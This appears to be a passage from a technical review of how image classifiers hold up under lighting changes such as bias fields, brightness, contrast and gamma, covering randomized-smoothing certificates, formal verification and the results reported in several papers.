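| Saliency map | 100% | 1.08% | 0.18% |
| Bias field | 38.69% | 7.57% | 14.05% |

The bias field was the weakest attack on ResNet50 but transferred best to the other networks. Tian and colleagues attribute this transfer to its smoothness. However, the bias field differs from the other attacks in being both smooth and multiplicative. They did not test a smooth additive field, and they tried a rough multiplicative one only in an example.

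Another of their experiments does suggest that smoothness helps the attack. When they removed the lowest powers of h and v, which describe the broadest changes in brightness, success on ResNet50 fell from 38.34% to 18.81%, and transfer to DenseNet121 fell from 14.42% to 2.19%. The field was multiplicative in both cases, so multiplication cannot explain the drop. But removing those powers may also have weakened the field over much of the image.

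The size of the changes is another possible explanation. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images only barely fool ResNet50 and are less likely to fool another network. In the bias field attack, only the penalties restrain B, with no fixed limit. The rates are also uncertain by a few points, because Tian and colleagues report the same settings twice, with 7.57% transfer to MobileNet in one table and 11.35% in the other.

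### What each global change leaves fixed

Many lighting tests apply one formula to the whole image. The main formulas differ in which pixel values they leave unchanged:

| Change | Fixed value | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift, x + 0.1 | none | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.1, clipped to 1 |
| Brightness factor, 0.8x | black | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Contrast of 0.8 about mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
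| Contrast of 0.8 about 0.2585 | 0.2585 | 0.052 | 0.252 | 0.852 |
| Gamma correction, x² | black and white | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Gamma correction, x^0.5 | black and white | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The term "brightness" is used inconsistently. It means a shift in some papers and a factor in others, such as *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), which concerns robots that surgeons operate remotely. Contrast scaling is multiplication about a chosen centre, μ + c(x − μ), and the choice of centre differs between papers. In *GC-ART* (2026), a paper on correcting poor lighting, contrast loss pulls values towards the mean of each colour channel. A result for "20% less contrast" is hard to interpret unless the centre is given.

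Gamma correction raises each pixel value x to a power γ, which is the same as multiplying x by x^(γ−1), so the factor depends on the pixel's brightness. With γ = 0.5, a pixel at 0.25 doubles, but one at 0.01 becomes ten times as bright. To keep a pixel at 0.25 within a ratio bound of 1.04, γ must stay between about 0.97 and 1.03.

### Proofs by random contrast and brightness

These changes have only one or two adjustable numbers, so it is much easier to prove that a classifier withstands them. Randomized smoothing with added pixel noise, as in Cohen and colleagues' work, is poorly suited to this. A brightness shift of b changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and has an ℓ2 size of 55b, so the radius of 0.32 in the earlier example covers a shift of only about 1.5 stored levels.

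Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, instead classify many copies of the image with random contrast and brightness, and return the most common answer. They write the change as e^k(x + b), with k and b drawn from normal distributions with standard deviations σ and τ. The method works because two such changes in a row amount to a single one:

e^(k₂)[e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂] = e^(k₁+k₂)(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

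If an attacker applies the first change and the classifier then applies random ones, the result is the same as applying a slightly different set of random changes to the original image. When the attacker's change is small compared with the random spread, the most common answer cannot change. For brightness alone, the limit on |b| follows the same formula as Cohen and colleagues' radius R, with τ in place of s. With τ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this covers shifts of up to 0.51, or about 130 stored levels. For contrast and brightness together, the condition becomes

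√[(k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²] < ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

after an adjustment to the two probabilities, because the attacker's contrast change rescales the random brightness by e^(−k).

Li and colleagues certified 500 test images from each dataset, using 100,000 random copies of each image. The last column shows an ordinary network's accuracy under attacks that search for the worst combination:

| Dataset | Limit on each change | Certified, brightness | Certified, contrast and brightness | Ordinary network, attacked with both |
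|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet | ±40% | 70.0% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

The limits apply to c and b in (1 + c)x + b. A contrast change about μ has b = −cμ, so |b| ≤ |c| when μ is between 0 and 1. The certificates in the fourth column therefore cover contrast changes about any centre in the pixel range.

These proofs do not account for clipping, which breaks their rule for combining changes. Brightening a white pixel (value 1) by 0.3 and then darkening it by 0.3 should return it to 1, but if the program clips after the first step, the pixel ends at 0.7. The certificates therefore do not strictly apply to an image that someone has brightened and saved. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends the approach to more combinations of changes, but it still requires the changes to combine exactly.

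### Gamma and the cost of rounding

Gamma correction avoids the clipping problem, because a power of a number between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1. Two corrections in a row also combine, with their exponents multiplied: (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, draw random exponents from a Rayleigh distribution, which contains only positive numbers, and scale it so that half of them are below 1. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, the guarantee covers exponents between

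γ₁ = √(ln p_A / ln ½) and γ₂ = √(ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½).

For p_A = 0.9, the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.82. On a ratio scale, it extends further below 1 (a factor of about 2.6) than above it (a factor of 1.82).

The rule for exponents fails when the program saves the image in 8 bits. With γ = 2, a stored value of 10 becomes 0.39 and rounds to 0. All values from 0 to 11 become 0, so no later correction can separate them.

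Muravev and Petiushko deal with this by adding a second layer of smoothing. For each random exponent, the program also classifies 50 copies with added pixel noise, which makes the answer robust to small rounding errors. This is expensive, so they used far fewer exponents. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10:

| Pixel values | Random exponents | Exponents covered | Error probability in each test | Certified |
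|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 1,000 | 0.154 to 2.44 | 0.001 | 81% |
| 8-bit | 40 | 0.71 to 1.33 | 0.001 | 13% |
| 8-bit | 40 | 0.71 to 1.33 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 8-bit | 20 | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.001 | 18% |
| 8-bit | 40 | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.01 | 33% |

The drop is even steeper than it looks from the percentages, because the intervals for rounded images are much narrower. Part of the drop comes from the small number of exponents. Even if all 40 give the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.84 at an error probability of 0.001. Muravev and Petiushko subtract another 0.11 for possible errors in the pixel-noise stage, and the remaining 0.73 gives an interval of at best about 0.67 to 1.37. More computing would help, but the added pixel noise would still reduce accuracy somewhat.

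A network with low certified accuracy may still resist real gamma changes. On unrounded images, a network trained on random gamma exponents resisted gamma changes about as well without smoothing as with it, so smoothing mainly added a proof of robustness.

### Contrast as an extra input

A verifier can prove robustness for the network itself, without random copies. Given a set of inputs and enough time, this program either proves that none of them changes the network's answer or finds one that does. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied a verifier to an Airbus prototype that classifies 32 × 32 greyscale images as aircraft, vehicles, people or none of these.

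To test contrast, they put a new layer in front of the network. Its only input is the contrast factor c, and it computes each pixel as

xᵢ′ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ).

For a given image, xᵢ − μ is a constant and serves as the weight on c, while μ is the bias. The verifier then searches the range of one number instead of 1,024 pixel values. Each image needs its own version of the layer, because if xᵢ were unknown too, its product with c would not be linear. For brightness, the new layer adds one shared input b to every pixel.

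The table shows how many correctly classified images the verifier proved safe. The contrast column is out of 1,145 images and uses μ = 0.2585, the mean pixel value. The other two columns are out of the 1,097 images for which the analysis finished within its overall time limit.

| Limit | One contrast factor | One brightness shift | A separate shift for each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,103 (96%) | 1,073 (98%) | 14 (1%) |
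| 0.2 | 1,065 (93%) | 1,044 (95%) | at most 10 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 839 (73%) | 958 (87%) | not tested |

The last column includes some images that the verifier could not decide. At a limit of 0.1, it found a misclassification for 829 images and left 254 undecided. Even so, the same network at the same limit went from 98% of images proved safe to at least 76% proved unsafe, only because each pixel could change separately.

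Clipping is less of a problem for a verifier than for smoothing. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, add it as another layer,

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)),

where ReLU(x) is x for positive values and 0 otherwise. This formula leaves values between 0 and 1 alone and moves any others to the nearer end of the range. ReLU is already the most common building block in these networks, so verifiers can handle it.

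### One factor is not many

A proof for one global factor c covers very few of the images that a separate factor for each pixel can produce. Varying c moves a 1,024-pixel image along a straight line, which is a tiny part of the 1,024-dimensional box that separate factors can reach.

In the linear approximation, the largest predicted rise in the loss from one shared factor on the raw pixel scale is r · |Σxᵢgᵢ|, so pixels with opposite gradients offset each other. Separate factors for each pixel avoid this and raise the maximum to r · Σ|xᵢgᵢ|. For the earlier three-pixel example, with x = (0, 0.4, 1), g = (5, 1, −0.5) and r = 0.04, the rise is 0.004 with a shared factor and 0.036 with separate ones.

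A classifier that withstands separate factors for each pixel also withstands a single factor for the whole image, within the same limits, because an attacker who sets the factors separately can make them all equal. The same is true of brightness shifts. This casts doubt on a conclusion in DiSanto and Aghdam's *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*. The paper reports 23 errors under brightness shifts and only one under separate pixel changes for a small network that reads chest X-rays, and infers that shifts expose more severe failures. But it allowed shifts of up to 10 stored levels and separate changes of at most 5. With equal limits, any image that fails under a shift also fails under separate changes.

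Bias fields lie between these extremes because each pixel has its own factor, but an attacker cannot choose the factors independently. Henriksen and Lomuscio trained networks against fields with 16 coefficients. They built on the encoding in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, which puts the field into an extra layer much like the one for contrast. During training, their program computes an upper bound on the worst loss over all permitted fields and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound.

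The simplest way to compute such a bound tracks a separate range for each value in the network and forgets that the pixels move together. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that for a brightness shift it gives exactly the same bounds as for separate pixel changes, so it throws away the advantage of having one shared number. They therefore used bounds that keep track of how values depend on the coefficients. At their largest limit, which lets the constant part of the field vary by what appears to be 40%, the results were:

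| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | Brain MRI, clean | Brain MRI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Separate ranges | 46.3% | 35.2% | 87.4% | 44.3% |
| Bounds that track dependence | 76.6% | 62.9% | 97.4% | 96.6% |

On the MRI scans, the network gained a guarantee for nearly every image and lost almost no accuracy. Training took about nine times as long as usual on CIFAR-10 and almost thirty times as long on the scans.

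Recent verification work has mostly considered global changes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models changes in brightness and contrast with one factor and one shift for the whole image. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests driving networks at 80% to 120% of the original brightness, and at ranges as wide as 50% to 150%.

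*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid choosing a formula in advance. The method finds each image's 500 nearest neighbours in the data, identifies the directions in which those neighbours differ most, and adds more random noise along those directions than along others. The guarantee then covers an ellipsoid that extends furthest in those directions. On a test of whether a face is smiling, certified accuracy at a noise setting of 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise in all directions.

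The comparison is uneven because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods and the guarantees cover different regions. The network was also not trained on noisy images, although using equal noise in all directions normally requires such training. The test used only 100 images. For lighting, the main drawback is that the ellipsoid has at most 500 dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixel values. The guarantee does not cover a contrast change or bias field that lies even slightly outside those dimensions.

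Existing verifiers could prove safety against a separate factor for each pixel, because they already accept a separate range for each input. On the raw pixel scale, a limit of r means that each pixel lies between (1 − r)x and (1 + r)x. The success rate could be low, however. For images as bright as the runway set, r = 0.2 would allow an average change of about 0.05 per pixel, and at an additive limit of 0.05 the verifier proved only 235 of the 1,097 images safe.
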